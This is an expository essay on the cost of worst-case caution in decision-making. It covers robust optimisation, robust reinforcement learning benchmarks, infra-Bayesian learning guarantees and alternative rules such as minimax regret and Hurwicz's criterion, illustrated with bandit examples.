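*The Price of Robustness* (2004), by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, made the loss from caution a central topic in operations research. Their method is for plans that must satisfy constraints whose numbers are uncertain. Earlier worst-case methods assumed that every number could be as bad as possible at once. Theirs lets the planner set a limit on how many are assumed to go wrong together.

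Suppose a van has 120 minutes for deliveries that should take 10 minutes each but may take 12. A planner who trusts the estimates can schedule 12 deliveries, while one who assumes every delivery will be late can schedule only 10. A planner who allows for up to five late deliveries can schedule 11, since 11 × 10 + 5 × 2 = 120. If each delivery has an independent 20% chance of being late, the 11-delivery plan will run over only about 1% of the time, and eliminating that risk would mean giving up one more delivery.

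The set here contains possible delivery times, not probability distributions. The planner makes one decision and learns nothing along the way. In the trap bandit, by contrast, the unknown fact stays fixed for the whole game, so an agent willing to experiment could discover it. The trap bandit also has no counterpart to the budget, because its agent is uncertain about only one thing. In both problems, the most extreme possibility in the set determines the plan, and removing a few unlikely extremes can greatly reduce the loss from caution.

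### Robots and games with uncertain dynamics

Robust reinforcement learning applies the maximin rule to an agent that acts over many steps. The set of possibilities usually consists of models of how the environment moves from one state to the next, all within some distance of an estimated model. A Bayesian would weight these models and update the weights as evidence came in. In the tests below, researchers train a policy for the worst model in the set, then freeze it, so it cannot adapt to a mild environment, and measure its reward in different environments.

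The loss in the estimated environment has often been modest. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) reports that when the environment matched the model, the average return was 0.366 with ordinary training and between about 0.33 and 0.35 with robust training, a loss of 4% to 10%. When the environment differed greatly from the model, the return was 0.037 with ordinary training and 0.254 with robust training that used a set of radius 0.2.

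Robust training lowers the return by between 0.016 and 0.036 in the mild environment and raises it by 0.217 in the harsh one. By the same calculation as in the trap bandit, someone who expected one of these two environments would do better with robust training if the probability of the harsh one was above a threshold between 7% and 14%. Most of the protection came with little loss in the mild environment, since a radius of 0.1 was enough to raise the return in the harsh one to 0.214.

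With a narrower set, the loss can almost disappear. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) describes a test on a simulated pendulum whose motor sometimes pushes the wrong way. The ordinary agent trained for a reversal rate of 10%, and the robust agent prepared for rates of up to 25%. Their returns differed little when the motor reversed on 5% of steps or never. At 25%, the robust agent scored about 129 points more (confidence interval 95 to 164). The worst case in this test is a somewhat less reliable motor, so a policy that copes with it needs few precautions that would be wasteful with a reliable motor. In the trap bandit, by contrast, the worst case changes which arm is best.

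The loss can also depend on which way the model is wrong. In the gambler's problem, a player stakes money on repeated flips of a coin. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) tested planners that allowed for different amounts of error in their model of the coin. The more cautious planners did better when the real chance of winning a flip was 60% or less, but they could do worse when it was higher.

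### Attacks on what the agent sees

Another branch of robust reinforcement learning assumes that the agent understands its environment but can't fully trust its sensors. An attacker may change each sensor reading by up to a fixed amount, so the altered readings lie in a small box around the true ones. The attacker can pick a new point in the box at every step. Researchers who train image classifiers against adversarial examples use the same kind of set, with pixels in place of sensor readings. This set differs from a set of priors because the agent is uncertain about the present reading, and nothing it learned about earlier attacks would shrink the box.

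In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained simulated robots to move forward and then attacked them. They started from two existing robust methods. WocaR-RL steers the robot towards actions whose worst-case value is high, and Radial trains it against the most harmful readings in the box. They added a penalty called SA, which discourages the robot from acting differently when its readings change slightly. Each robot faced 2,328 trained attackers.

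The table gives the average reward per run without the penalty and with it. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how likely an attack must be for the penalty to raise the expected reward.

| Robot | Base method | No attack: without SA, with SA | Worst attack: without SA, with SA | Break-even chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | WocaR-RL | 5,666, 4,786 | −89, 4,397 | 16% |
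| Hopper | WocaR-RL | 3,317, 3,147 | 596, 1,151 | 24% |
| Walker2d | WocaR-RL | 6,403, 4,800 | 185, 4,444 | 27% |
| HalfCheetah | Radial | 4,054, 5,272 | 4,028, 4,614 | always pays |
| Hopper | Radial | 3,487, 2,877 | 859, 1,054 | 76% |
| Walker2d | Radial | 3,114, 4,588 | 543, 3,977 | always pays |

In four of the six pairs, the extra robustness lowered the reward when nobody attacked, from 5% for Hopper with WocaR-RL to 25% for Walker2d. The break-even chances for these four pairs are all far above the trap bandit's 4%. In the other two pairs, the penalty raised the reward even when nobody attacked.

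Those two gains are possible because Andam and colleagues compared pairs of trained neural networks, and neither network in a pair need be the best or the most cautious policy available. The price of robustness can't be negative because we get it by comparing the maximin policy with the best policy for the environment. A penalty that makes the robot's behaviour smoother may help it learn to run. The results also vary a good deal between runs. For Hopper with WocaR-RL and SA, the standard deviation without an attack was 712, four times the measured loss.

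The comparison leaves out an ordinary agent with no robust training, so it can't show the full loss from robustness. It shows how much performance a robot that already has some protection loses when one more layer is added. The way the researchers chose their robots may also make that loss look smaller. They first selected the ones that did well without an attack, then dropped those that did badly against a small group of attackers, and reported the most robust of the rest.

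Some of the loss in such tests comes from preparing for the wrong strength of attack. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents trained against one fixed strength were robust to attacks of that strength, but much less robust to far weaker or stronger ones. Training on a random mixture of strengths protected agents over a wider range. Such a mixture is closer to a Bayesian prior over attacks than to a worst case.

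### A benchmark where the robust methods lead

The largest recent comparison, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to show no loss. It tested 14 robust and six standard algorithms under 220 kinds of disturbance, such as changed friction, noisy sensors and delayed commands. It scored them all on a common scale, where 0 and 100 are fixed reference returns for each task. On average, the robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest disturbances and 5.1 points higher under the strongest.

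One might expect the opposite pattern if caution greatly lowered performance in mild conditions. But the 10.3 points don't measure how much robustness lowers performance when the model is right, because even the mildest group consists of disturbed environments. Some of the robust algorithms also build on stronger learning methods, which Chen and colleagues note partly explains the gains. Two versions of a robust method called ATLA trained for about 5 million steps, while the standard algorithm they build on trained for 2 million.

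Several of the "robust" algorithms don't use the maximin rule either. DR-SAC, which performed best under changed physics and delayed commands, uses domain randomisation. In the robot-running tasks, it drew properties such as gravity and motor strength at random from within 10% of their normal values at the start of each training episode. In effect, it learned to maximise average performance under a uniform prior. Its success is evidence for training on varied environments, which a Bayesian would also recommend, but it is little evidence of how much performance is lost by planning for the worst environment.

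The benchmark also shows that protection can fall far short when the set is wrong. Methods didn't reliably do best against the type of disturbance they were designed for. Chen and colleagues then applied several disturbances at once to the strongest robust method that learns by interacting with its environment and the strongest that learns from fixed data. Both scored less than half of what they had scored without disturbances.

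## Can an infra-Bayesian agent learn that its environment is not hostile?

The agents in these tests had little chance to learn that their environment was not hostile, because researchers had either left out the weights that evidence could change or frozen the trained policies. Defenders of infra-Bayesianism reply that its agents normally consider many hypotheses, called laws, and can learn which are true.

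A reader found worst-case reasoning suspicious because in the worst case a person has a fatal stroke in the next few seconds, and nobody chooses a plan by how well it does in that case. Kosoy replied that the agent plans for the worst case only within each law, and that it also has a prior over laws. One of those laws can cap the probability of a stroke in the next few seconds, and the agent would learn that law and plan accordingly. On her account, the agent assumes the worst only about what it has no way of knowing.

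This describes the rule correctly. Even a law that allows an immediate fatal stroke does not change which plan the agent prefers if the law has its own weight, because it adds the same amount to every plan's value. It would leave the agent unable to choose between plans only if the agent merged it with the other laws into a union.

When an agent has a long future, it is worthwhile to test a favorable law, even an unlikely one. Suppose an agent may bet a dollar at even odds on each odd-numbered bit of a string. One of its laws leaves those bits open, and another makes each of them 1 with probability 0.9, independently. The agent could bet on 1 every time and stop permanently if it ever falls 20 dollars behind. Under the first law, this plan loses at most 20 dollars, whatever Murphy does. Under the second, it gains 80 cents a bet on average, or about 8,000 dollars over 10,000 bets. The plan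 is better than never betting if the second law has a weight above about 0.25%.

But the agent's list of laws limits what it can know. In the interval bandit, an agent whose only law gives the two ranges (0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1, 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2) can never conclude that arm 1 will keep giving a reward 70% of the time. The only reason is that its designer left out a law.

### Learning while Murphy interferes

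In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi gives a short proof that agents can learn the simplest kind of law, an infra-bandit. Under such a law, the distributions Murphy may choose from in a round depend only on the arm the agent pulls in that round. A class of laws is learnable if an agent, given enough rounds, can bring its average regret per round close to zero under every law in the class. Regret is measured against the law's maximin value.

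Suppose there are finitely many arms, and the agent usually pulls the one with the highest average reward so far but occasionally tries the others. These trials become rarer over time but never stop. Let *V*\* be the maximin value of the true law, and let *x*\* be an arm that guarantees it. Every pull of *x*\* has an expected reward of at least *V*\*, whatever Murphy does, so after enough pulls its average is very likely to be close to *V*\* or above it. Outside its trials, the agent pulls a different arm only if that arm's average is at least as high. So every arm it uses regularly averages about *V*\* or more, and the trials become too rare to affect its long-run average reward.

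Murphy knows the agent's policy and can try to mislead it. In the interval bandit, he could let arm 1 pay 70% of the time for 1,000 pulls and then cut this to 30%. If arm 2 has averaged 0.4, the agent will stay on arm 1 for about 3,000 more pulls, until arm 1's average has also fallen to 0.4. But the agent will still have averaged 0.4 a round, which is all that the law guaranteed, because Murphy can take back only the extra money he paid out earlier.

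The result extends to any countably infinite set of laws whose finite subsets are all learnable, because the agent can consider more laws as its horizon lengthens. Kosoy has also proved learnability for laws with finitely many hidden states, as long as the agent can get from any state to any other whatever Murphy does.

These proofs only require that some policy learns the class, but an agent that maximises the weighted value *V*(π) learns it too. Regret under a law is never negative, because no policy can guarantee more than the maximin value. Therefore

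$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\Lambda_i)\;\leq\;\frac{1}{\zeta(\Lambda_i)}\sum_j \zeta(\Lambda_j)\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\Lambda_j).$$

Maximising *V*(π) minimises the sum on the right. If the class is learnable, the sum per round shrinks to zero, and so does the regret per round under every law with positive weight. A low weight only delays this. If the sum is one dollar, the regret under a law with a weight of 0.02 could be as high as 50 dollars.

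### When several laws are true

Appel and Kosoy define regret separately for each law. Let *V* with subscript Λ be the law's maximin value per round, and write θ ⊨ Λ if the environment θ obeys Λ. The regret Reg(π, Λ, *T*) is the largest expected shortfall from *T* times that value that the policy π can have over *T* rounds in any such environment. Because this holds for every law that the environment obeys, the agent's expected total reward is at least

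$$\max_{\Lambda:\,\theta\,\models\,\Lambda}\big(T\,V_\Lambda-\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\Lambda,T)\big).$$

This is the precise form of Appel and Kosoy's passing remark that a learner with low regret on every law earns at least about as much as the best true guarantee. That remark is the strongest answer to the worry about lost reward.

In the interval bandit, when the probabilities were a steady 0.7 and 0.4, the maximin agent stayed on arm 2 and earned an average of 300 dollars less over 1,000 rounds than it would have on arm 1. If we add a second law, the point law on which the probabilities are exactly 0.7 and 0.4, both laws are true in this steady world. The original law guarantees 0.4 dollars a round and the point law guarantees 0.7, so the benchmark rises to 0.7. An agent that always pulls arm 2 then has a regret of 0.3 dollars a round under the point law, so any agent with low regret must pull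 arm 1 nearly all the time. If its regret is at most 30 dollars over 1,000 rounds, it can pull arm 2 at most 100 times on average.

The agent can do this without giving up much protection. Suppose it pulls arm 1 and compares its winnings with a standard of 40 cents a pull. If it ever falls five dollars behind, it switches to arm 2 for good. Under the interval law, its total winnings over the whole game are then, on average, at most $5.40 below that standard, whatever Murphy does. In the steady world, arm 1 beats the standard by an average of 30 cents a pull, and the chance of ever falling five dollars behind is about two in a million.

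So over 1,000 rounds the agent gives up at most $5.40 of its guarantee for an almost certain gain of about $300 if the world is steady. Even if the point law has a weight of only 2%, an infra-Bayesian agent prefers this plan to always pulling arm 2.

The agent never establishes that its environment is harmless, because a hostile environment can behave mildly for any length of time and then change. Kosoy and Pathak say that their own learner may similarly never discover everything the adversary is free to do, but that it doesn't need to know about options the adversary never uses. The agent in the steady world can likewise collect 70 cents a round without ruling out that arm 1 will turn bad in a later round.

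### What the agent still loses

Let *V* with subscript θ be the best average reward that any policy could earn in the true environment. If Λ is the true law with the highest guarantee, the agent loses at most

$$T\,(V_\theta-V_\Lambda)+\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\Lambda,T).$$

The second term includes the loss from exploring, and it becomes negligible per round in a long game. The first term grows with every round, and only a better list of laws can reduce it.

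Suppose arms 1 and 2 give a reward with fixed probabilities of 0.65 and 0.45. The point law of 0.7 and 0.4 is now false, so the only true law on the list is the interval law, whose guarantee is still 0.4. Low regret no longer requires the agent to pull arm 1, so the agent could lose 0.2 per round on average by staying on arm 2.

The agent doesn't need the exact point law to avoid this. A law that puts arm 1 between 0.6 and 0.7 and arm 2 between 0.4 and 0.5 guarantees 0.6, so the agent would lose at most 0.05 a round, plus its regret. The law and its guarantee still hold if arm 1's probability drifts unpredictably between 0.6 and 0.7. Here the agent has an advantage over a Bayesian who considers only fixed probabilities, because the agent can rely on the lower limit without modeling the drift.

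Sixteen such laws, each with ranges 0.1 wide, cover every steady world in the interval bandit. Ranges 0.01 wide would require 1,600. A longer list makes learning harder, but not by much. Appel and Kosoy build a predictor whose total squared error over the whole game, on a standard measure of distance between distributions, is at most

$$\ln\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

where *N* is the number of laws and δ is the probability that the bound fails. If δ is 1%, the bound rises only from 8.1 to 12.7 when the list grows from 17 laws to 1,601, counting the original interval law in both cases.

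The predictor works like a betting market in which each law has a bettor. If a law is true, its bettor wins money whenever the market's prediction falls outside what the law allows. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the predictions kept violating a true law, its bettor would eventually have more money than that total, which is impossible, so the violations must be limited.

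Another bettor, the pessimist, wins money when the market predicts more reward than the agent receives. Suppose a true law guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm that gives 0.8, while the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction satisfies the law, so the law's bettor doesn't bet against it. Without the pessimist, the agent could overestimate that arm forever.

### How fast the agent learns

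The algorithm in Kosoy's 2024 thesis keeps a set of hypotheses that the evidence hasn't ruled out. It selects the one with the highest guaranteed value and pulls the best arm under that hypothesis until the average outcome is informative enough to shrink the set, then selects again. The agent earns the guaranteed value if the hypothesis is true, and drops the hypothesis if the rewards fall far enough short to contradict it. It is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true, but cautious about whatever each hypothesis leaves open. The five-dollar rule similarly acts on the point law until the evidence against it becomes too expensive.

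Kosoy's bound on regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but it also includes logarithmic factors and constants that can be large. Over a million rounds, the square root alone is only 1,000, or 0.001 a round. But in a small problem with three possible outcomes, a two-dimensional family of hypotheses and the most favourable values for the other quantities, the bound at Kosoy's suggested settings drops below the largest possible loss only after about 30 million rounds. The algorithm may well do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

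For problems with a gap, Kosoy's bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. A problem has a gap if, whenever a hypothesis guarantees at least as much reward as the truth does but its best arm is actually a worse one, its predictions for that arm differ from the truth by at least a fixed distance. There is no such gap when a hostile environment can imitate a mild one. In the interval bandit, for example, Murphy can make arm 1 give a reward 70% of the time for as long as he likes, as the point law predicts.

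In 2025, Appel and Kosoy reduced the dependence on the dimension of the hypothesis space from its square to the dimension itself. They also extended the square-root rate to episodic reinforcement learning, where the agent passes through several states before each restart. With *H* steps per episode, *S* states, *A* actions and *T* episodes, their regret bound is

$$\tilde{O}\big(H\sqrt{S^3 A T}\big),$$

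where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew with *T* to the power 2/3. Over a million episodes, that power is 10,000, ten times the square root.

Their result covers every law of this kind whose rewards stay within a fixed bound. The interval bandit is the simplest case, with one state and one step, so their agent could consider all the interval and point laws at once. Its average loss would shrink to zero in every steady world. They leave open whether a computationally efficient algorithm can achieve the square-root rate.

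In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak published an efficient algorithm for a narrower class of problems. Its running time is polynomial in the problem size and the number of rounds, and its regret again grows with the square root of *T*, up to logarithmic factors. In these problems, each arm is a point in one ball and each outcome is a point in another, the reward is linear, and each law is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the expected outcome. The traffic model in Kosoy's thesis has equations like these, since it fixes the expected total of beach and cinema trips but not the split between them.

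The learner maintains an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arms and average outcomes it considers possible. In a first version, it plays each arm for a block of *n* rounds and enlarges the ellipsoid if the average outcome falls outside. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so there are only about log *n* of them. A block that leads to an enlargement may lose up to about *n*, while any other block loses about √*n*. The total is roughly

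$$n\log n+\frac{T}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which is smallest when *n* is about *T* to the power 2/3, and the regret is then of that order too. The improved version ends a block as soon as the outcomes are far enough outside the ellipsoid, which lowers the regret to about √*T*. Kosoy and Pathak credit this improvement to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model that they gave their notes.

No learner can beat the square-root rate across this class, because the class contains stochastic linear bandits, where each arm's expected reward is a fixed but unknown weighted sum of its features. Researchers already knew that regret in those bandits must grow at least as fast as √*T*. So for this class, letting an adversary choose whatever the law leaves open doesn't worsen regret's growth rate, although the benchmark is weaker when the law does leave something open.

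Small extensions of the class are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for them would also solve many famous problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. This happens if the space of outcomes is a simplex (the set of probability distributions over a finite list) instead of a ball, if the arms form a general polytope, or if the constraints have a slightly more complicated algebraic form. In all three cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true law is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where finding the best arm under a known law is easy but learning the law is hard.

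The simplex result is a serious limit because a simplex is the natural way to represent outcomes that come in distinct kinds. In another example from Kosoy's thesis, a doctor adjusts a patient's medicines each month and sees which of three symptoms occur. Studies give the probabilities for two of them, while the third is unpredictable. With three symptoms there are only eight possible outcomes, which a computer can handle, but with 30 there would be about a billion.

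Kosoy found that laws that set only a minimum or a range for the expected reward, like those in the interval bandit, often have poor regret bounds when the agent observes only the reward. Her thesis mostly uses equations on richer outcomes instead. With only a few arms, these laws do little harm, because algorithms for adversarial bandits still learn at the square-root rate.

### Why the benchmark is the guaranteed value

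A stricter benchmark compares the agent with the best action in hindsight, the single arm that would have earned the most over the rounds played. It would have required the agent to find arm 1 in the steady world of 0.65 and 0.45, even with no law describing that world. Kosoy gives up this benchmark because, with many possible actions, an agent can meet it only if the reward varies across actions in a regular way.

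The traffic computer may have to work without that regularity. It can choose from infinitely many light settings, and drivers may change their routes abruptly once a red light lasts a second too long, so it can infer little from the settings it has tried about how an untried one would have done. But if it learns the expected total number of leisure trips, it can work out what each setting guarantees, including settings it has never used.

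The benchmark can also be misleading when the environment reacts to the agent. Suppose an agent repeatedly plays a game with a partner who copies the agent's previous move. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Defecting would have earned more in every round if the partner's moves had stayed the same, so an agent with low hindsight regret must defect almost always. Its partner then does the same, and the agent earns about 1 a round when it could have earned 3 by cooperating. An agent that learns the law that its partner copies its last move will cooperate, because under that law cooperating guarantees 3 a round.

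With only a few arms and an environment that obeys a bandit law, an agent can aim for both the best guarantee and the performance of the best fixed arm in hindsight. The arm with the best guarantee is one of the fixed arms, so an agent that does as well as the best of them also gets that guarantee.

### Mistakes that the agent cannot undo

The learning results assume that the agent can recover from its experiments. Matolcsi gives a standard example of what happens when it can't. In one environment, one first move sends the agent to Heaven, where it gets the best possible outcome forever, and the other sends it to Hell. In a second environment, the moves are reversed. The agent must make this irreversible move without evidence, so no policy can have low regret in both environments. Each environment is a point law, so infra-Bayesian learning theory has the same problem as the classical theory.

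The trap bandit doesn't contain a trap in this sense. An agent that gives "safe" and "risky" separate weights can keep pulling the better arm until the trap goes off. In a risky world this happens after about 100 pulls on average, with an average loss of 9.6 per pull, so the agent loses about 960 by the time it finds out. That loss is large in a short game but negligible per round in a long enough one.

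Suppose instead that the first pull of arm 1 might end all future rewards. This possibility has a prior weight of *w*, and otherwise the arms give rewards of 0.7 and 0.4 every round. Arm 1 then has an expected reward of 0.7(1 − *w*) a round, and arm 2 has 0.4. The agent should try arm 1 only if *w* is below about 43%, however long the game is. Its choice depends entirely on its prior, and a regret bound can't be used to check whether that prior was reasonable. Matolcsi notes that the real world is full of traps like this, including death. An agent therefore can't learn by experiment that its environment is mild if a mistake there could be final.

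### Good luck that no law explains

A regret bound limits how far the agent falls behind its benchmark, but it doesn't stop an agent that is ahead from wasting its lead. In the earlier example, Murphy let arm 1 pay well for 1,000 pulls, which put the agent 300 dollars ahead of its guarantee. The agent then lost all 300 dollars over 3,000 bad pulls, and its regret was still zero.

The same is true of Matolcsi's agent, which knows a hot stove burns but may touch it after some unexpected sunshine and a lucky coin. Its good luck gives it more reward than its laws guarantee, so it can burn its hand and still have low regret. A sharper law would remove this surplus. For example, an agent that holds the point law in the steady interval bandit has a benchmark of 0.7, which leaves it no surplus.

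Matolcsi's compromise, a law that also caps the average damage from everything except the stove, is meant as a repair of this kind. If the agent holds a family of such laws with different caps, a mild world will obey one with a low cap, and the agent's benchmark will be close to the reward it actually gets. The agent could then waste little reward without falling below its benchmark, even though it can't explain why things are going well.

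The interval bandit shows why Matolcsi thinks no fixed averaging period works in every world. Suppose arm 1 alternates between good spells, when it pays 70% of the time, and bad spells, when it pays 30%. Each spell is twice as long as the one before. A law that requires at least ten good rounds in every hundred becomes false once a bad spell lasts longer than 90 rounds, and a law with a longer fixed period eventually fails too. Yet good rounds always make up at least a third of the total, so arm 1 averages at least 0.43. If arm 2 steadily pays 0.4, arm 1 is better in the long run, but no true law in the family implies this.

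Averaging over the agent's whole life conflicts with the definition of learnability. The definition fixes the laws first and then lengthens the agent's life, so the time needed to test any one law becomes a negligible share of the total. But testing a law about the whole lifetime takes a sizeable share of it, however long the agent lives.

The objection shows that this family can't cover every mild world, but this matters less because many good and bad spells have a limited length. A law that averages over several years would cope with the seasons and most runs of bad weather, and an agent could hold laws with many different periods. The repair fails only if the spells keep growing until they outlast all of those periods, or if the agent doesn't live long enough to test the periods it needs.

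The agent still needs a list of laws that can describe the mild worlds it may meet and that it can compute with. In a discussion of Matolcsi's essay, Kosoy called it natural to assume that a prior can be both rich and tractable. She pointed to deep learning, where simple algorithms do well across very different tasks, and suspected a mathematical reason for this. She also suggested that an agent could represent hypotheses symbolically, as people seem to do, and so consider far more of them than it could simulate. These are reasons for hope, but the efficient algorithm of October 2026 works only for linear laws on balls, and nobody has yet shown that an agent could learn efficiently with a list like the one a household robot would need.

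## Can another rule keep the protection at a lower price?

Until someone finds a rich list of laws that an agent can compute with, some of its uncertainty will remain inside its laws, where the agent assumes the worst. Other decision rules are less pessimistic about that uncertainty. Before comparing them, it helps to ask whether maximin actually provides caution.

### The Game of Drawers

Nate Soares (2014), in *Knightian uncertainty*, argues that a maximin agent is too defensive about whatever it counts as Knightian and gambles freely on everything else. In his example, the agent faces one of two boxes, each with drawers A and B. It doesn't know which box it faces and must open one of the drawers.

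| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% win $99,300 (average $3) | win $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% win $99,500 (average $5) | win $10 |

Soares expects most people to open B. An agent with Knightian uncertainty about the box opens A, because A is worth at least $3 on average, while B might be worth only $2. The agent loses $1,000 in 99% of cases.

Part of what looks wrong here has little to do with maximin, since a Bayesian who valued every dollar equally and knew that it faced Box 1 would also open drawer A. Soares avoids reckless bets by putting the caution into the utilities. He would refuse to pay $1,000,000 for a ticket that returns $2,000,001 if a coin lands heads, because losing a million hurts him more than winning a million helps. He would refuse the same bet on tails, but he would accept the two together, since the pair is a sure gain of one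 dollar. A maximin agent can have the same utilities, and if they penalise large losses enough, it will leave drawer A shut.

The more serious complaint is that the agent opens A to gain $1 in Box 1, even though doing so costs it $5 on average in Box 2. A Bayesian would open A only if it gave Box 1 a probability above 5/6.

The best reply is that the rule provides a guarantee. Kosoy argued to Filan that the minimum is a bound the agent can rely on without knowing how likely each possibility is. The opponent in Soares's essay instead defends maximin as a preference, saying that he cares only about the least convenient world. Wanting a guarantee is also a reason to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Gambles with known odds average out over many independent decisions, but wrong guesses about the box may not, because whoever supplies the boxes could supply Box 1 every time.

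The reply is sound, but it proves less than a defender of maximin might want. Drawer A's payoffs vary so much that the gain from the extra dollar would exceed the typical random fluctuation only after about 100 million rounds. The guarantee also doesn't determine whether an extra dollar in one box is worth $5 in the other. Kosoy's thesis describes the imagined opponent as a mathematical representation of risk-aversion about unquantifiable uncertainty, which sounds rather like a preference.

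Another of Soares's examples works only if the agent has no private coin. A tennis match is over, and the agent thinks its probability that Anabel won should be either 0 or 1, with Knightian uncertainty about which. Without a coin, it refuses a billion-to-one bet on a player of its choice, because that player may have lost. If it picks the player by a fair toss, it has a 50% chance of winning the bet whoever won the match, so under maximin it accepts.

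### Four other rules

Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. The agent chooses the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\mu}\;\Big(\max_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu^{\pi'}}[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu^{\pi}}[U]\Big).$$

The bracket compares a policy π with the best policy for the true environment *μ*. It is therefore the price of robustness, generalized from the maximin policy to any policy π. The rule keeps this quantity as low as possible across the whole set.

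Leonid Hurwicz suggested, in the same year, that the agent should look at the best case as well as the worst. It picks a weight α between 0 and 1 and values a policy at

$$\alpha\,\min_{\mu}\mathbb{E}_{\mu^{\pi}}[U]+(1-\alpha)\,\max_{\mu}\mathbb{E}_{\mu^{\pi}}[U].$$

Under a contamination rule, the agent has one prior *P* that it mostly trusts, and gives a weight ε to the possibility that *P* is wrong in the worst way its set allows:

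$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{P^{\pi}}[U]+\varepsilon\,\min_{\mu}\mathbb{E}_{\mu^{\pi}}[U].$$

An infra-Bayesian agent already follows the contamination rule if it gives weight 1 − ε to a law that allows only *P* and weight ε to a law that allows the whole set. So contamination is more a way to choose an infra-Bayesian agent's laws and weights than a rival to infra-Bayesianism.

The smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, has no minimum at all. The agent puts weights *wᵢ* on the distributions and values a policy at

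$$\sum_i w_i\,\phi\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_i^{\pi}}[U]\big),$$

where φ is an increasing function that flattens out, so bad averages count for more than good ones. If φ is a straight line, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. The more sharply φ bends, the closer the agent comes to maximin over the distributions that have positive weight.

In the Game of Drawers, opening B earns at most $1 less than the best choice, while opening A can earn up to $5 less. An agent that minimises its largest regret opens A one time in six. A Hurwicz agent opens A only if α is above 5/6.

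### The trap and the interval bandit

Suppose the agent in the trap bandit already knows which arm is better. The worse arm yields 0.3 a round, and the better arm yields 0.7 in a safe world and −9.3 in a risky one. If the agent pulls the better arm with probability *p*, its expected regret is 0.4(1 − *p*) in a safe world and 9.6*p* in a risky one. Its worst-case expected regret is smallest at *p* = 4%, where the two are equal.

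A Hurwicz agent values the better arm at 0.7 − 10α, which exceeds 0.3 only if α is below 4%. The contamination rule gives the same threshold for ε if the trusted prior assigns probability 1 to the world being safe. If that prior instead puts the risk at 1%, ε must be below about 3%. The greedy Bayesian's threshold was also 4%, because the choice under all these rules depends on the same possible gain of 0.4 and loss of 9.6.

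In the interval bandit, where arm 1 is worth 0.3 to 0.7 and arm 2 is worth 0.4 to 0.8, minimax regret changes the outcome much more. Pulling arm 1 can lose up to 0.5 a round relative to arm 2, and pulling arm 2 can lose up to 0.3 relative to arm 1. The agent therefore pulls arm 1 with the probability *p* that makes 0.5*p* equal to 0.3(1 − *p*), which is 37.5%.

| Per round | Maximin | Minimax regret |
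|---|---|---|
| Trap: chance of pulling the better arm | 0% | 4% |
| Trap: largest expected regret | 0.4 | 0.384 |
| Trap: guaranteed reward | 0.3 | −0.084 |
| Interval bandit: chance of pulling arm 1 | 0% | 37.5% |
| Interval bandit: largest expected regret | 0.3 | 0.1875 |
| Interval bandit: guaranteed reward | 0.4 | 0.3625 |

In the interval bandit, the agent gives up less than 0.04 of its guarantee and cuts its largest regret by more than 0.11. In the trap bandit, it gives up its whole guarantee and cuts its largest regret by 0.016. No rule there keeps the guarantee with low regret if the agent must commit permanently to one arm.

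A longer game changes this for minimax regret. Suppose the agent can also pull the better arm until the trap goes off and then switch for good. In a risky world, this plan loses about 609 on average over 100 rounds, and at most 960 on average however long the game lasts. Permanent avoidance loses 0.4 a round in a safe world. If the agent mixes only these two plans, it chooses to try the better arm with a probability of 6% in a game of 100 rounds, 29% in a game of 1,000 and 98% in a game of 100,000. In the longest game its largest expected regret is below 0.01 a round, and it still guarantees 0.29. So minimax regret, unlike maximin, can make an agent experiment without being told how likely the safe world is, provided that the game is long and the trap is survivable.

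### What each rule gives up

Minimax regret depends on a private coin. If the environment in the interval bandit could foresee each toss, it would make the arm the agent was about to pull worse than the other by as much as possible. The randomised plan would then have an expected regret of 0.375, while always pulling arm 2 would have 0.3. A minimax-regret agent without a coin would always pull arm 2, as a maximin agent does.

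A low cap on regret doesn't imply a low average loss, either. If every steady pair of probabilities is equally likely, the minimax-regret mixture loses about 0.066 a round, compared with 0.03 for always pulling arm 2, because the mixture pulls an arm that is usually worse more than a third of the time.

The stranger defect is that an option the agent never takes can change its choice between the others. If we add a third arm to the trap bandit, worth 5 in a safe world and −1,000 in a risky one, the agent never pulls it. But the new arm raises the regret of every other choice in a safe world, so the agent now pulls the trapped arm 47% of the time instead of 4%. Anyone able to add such options could steer the agent. A maximin agent would ignore the new arm and still get 0.3.

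Hurwicz's rule depends only on the best and worst cases, so it can't use information about what lies between them. In the interval bandit it always chooses arm 2, whatever α is, because both ends of arm 2's range are higher. Observations don't change the weight the rule puts on the worst case, and they can help only by ruling out one of the two extremes.

The contamination rule protects the agent in proportion to ε and otherwise relies on *P*. Suppose *P* assigns probability 1 to arm 1 of the interval bandit being worth 0.7 and arm 2 being worth 0.4. The agent then pulls arm 1 for any ε below 75%. If the arms are actually worth 0.3 and 0.8, it earns 0.5 less per round than it would from arm 2.

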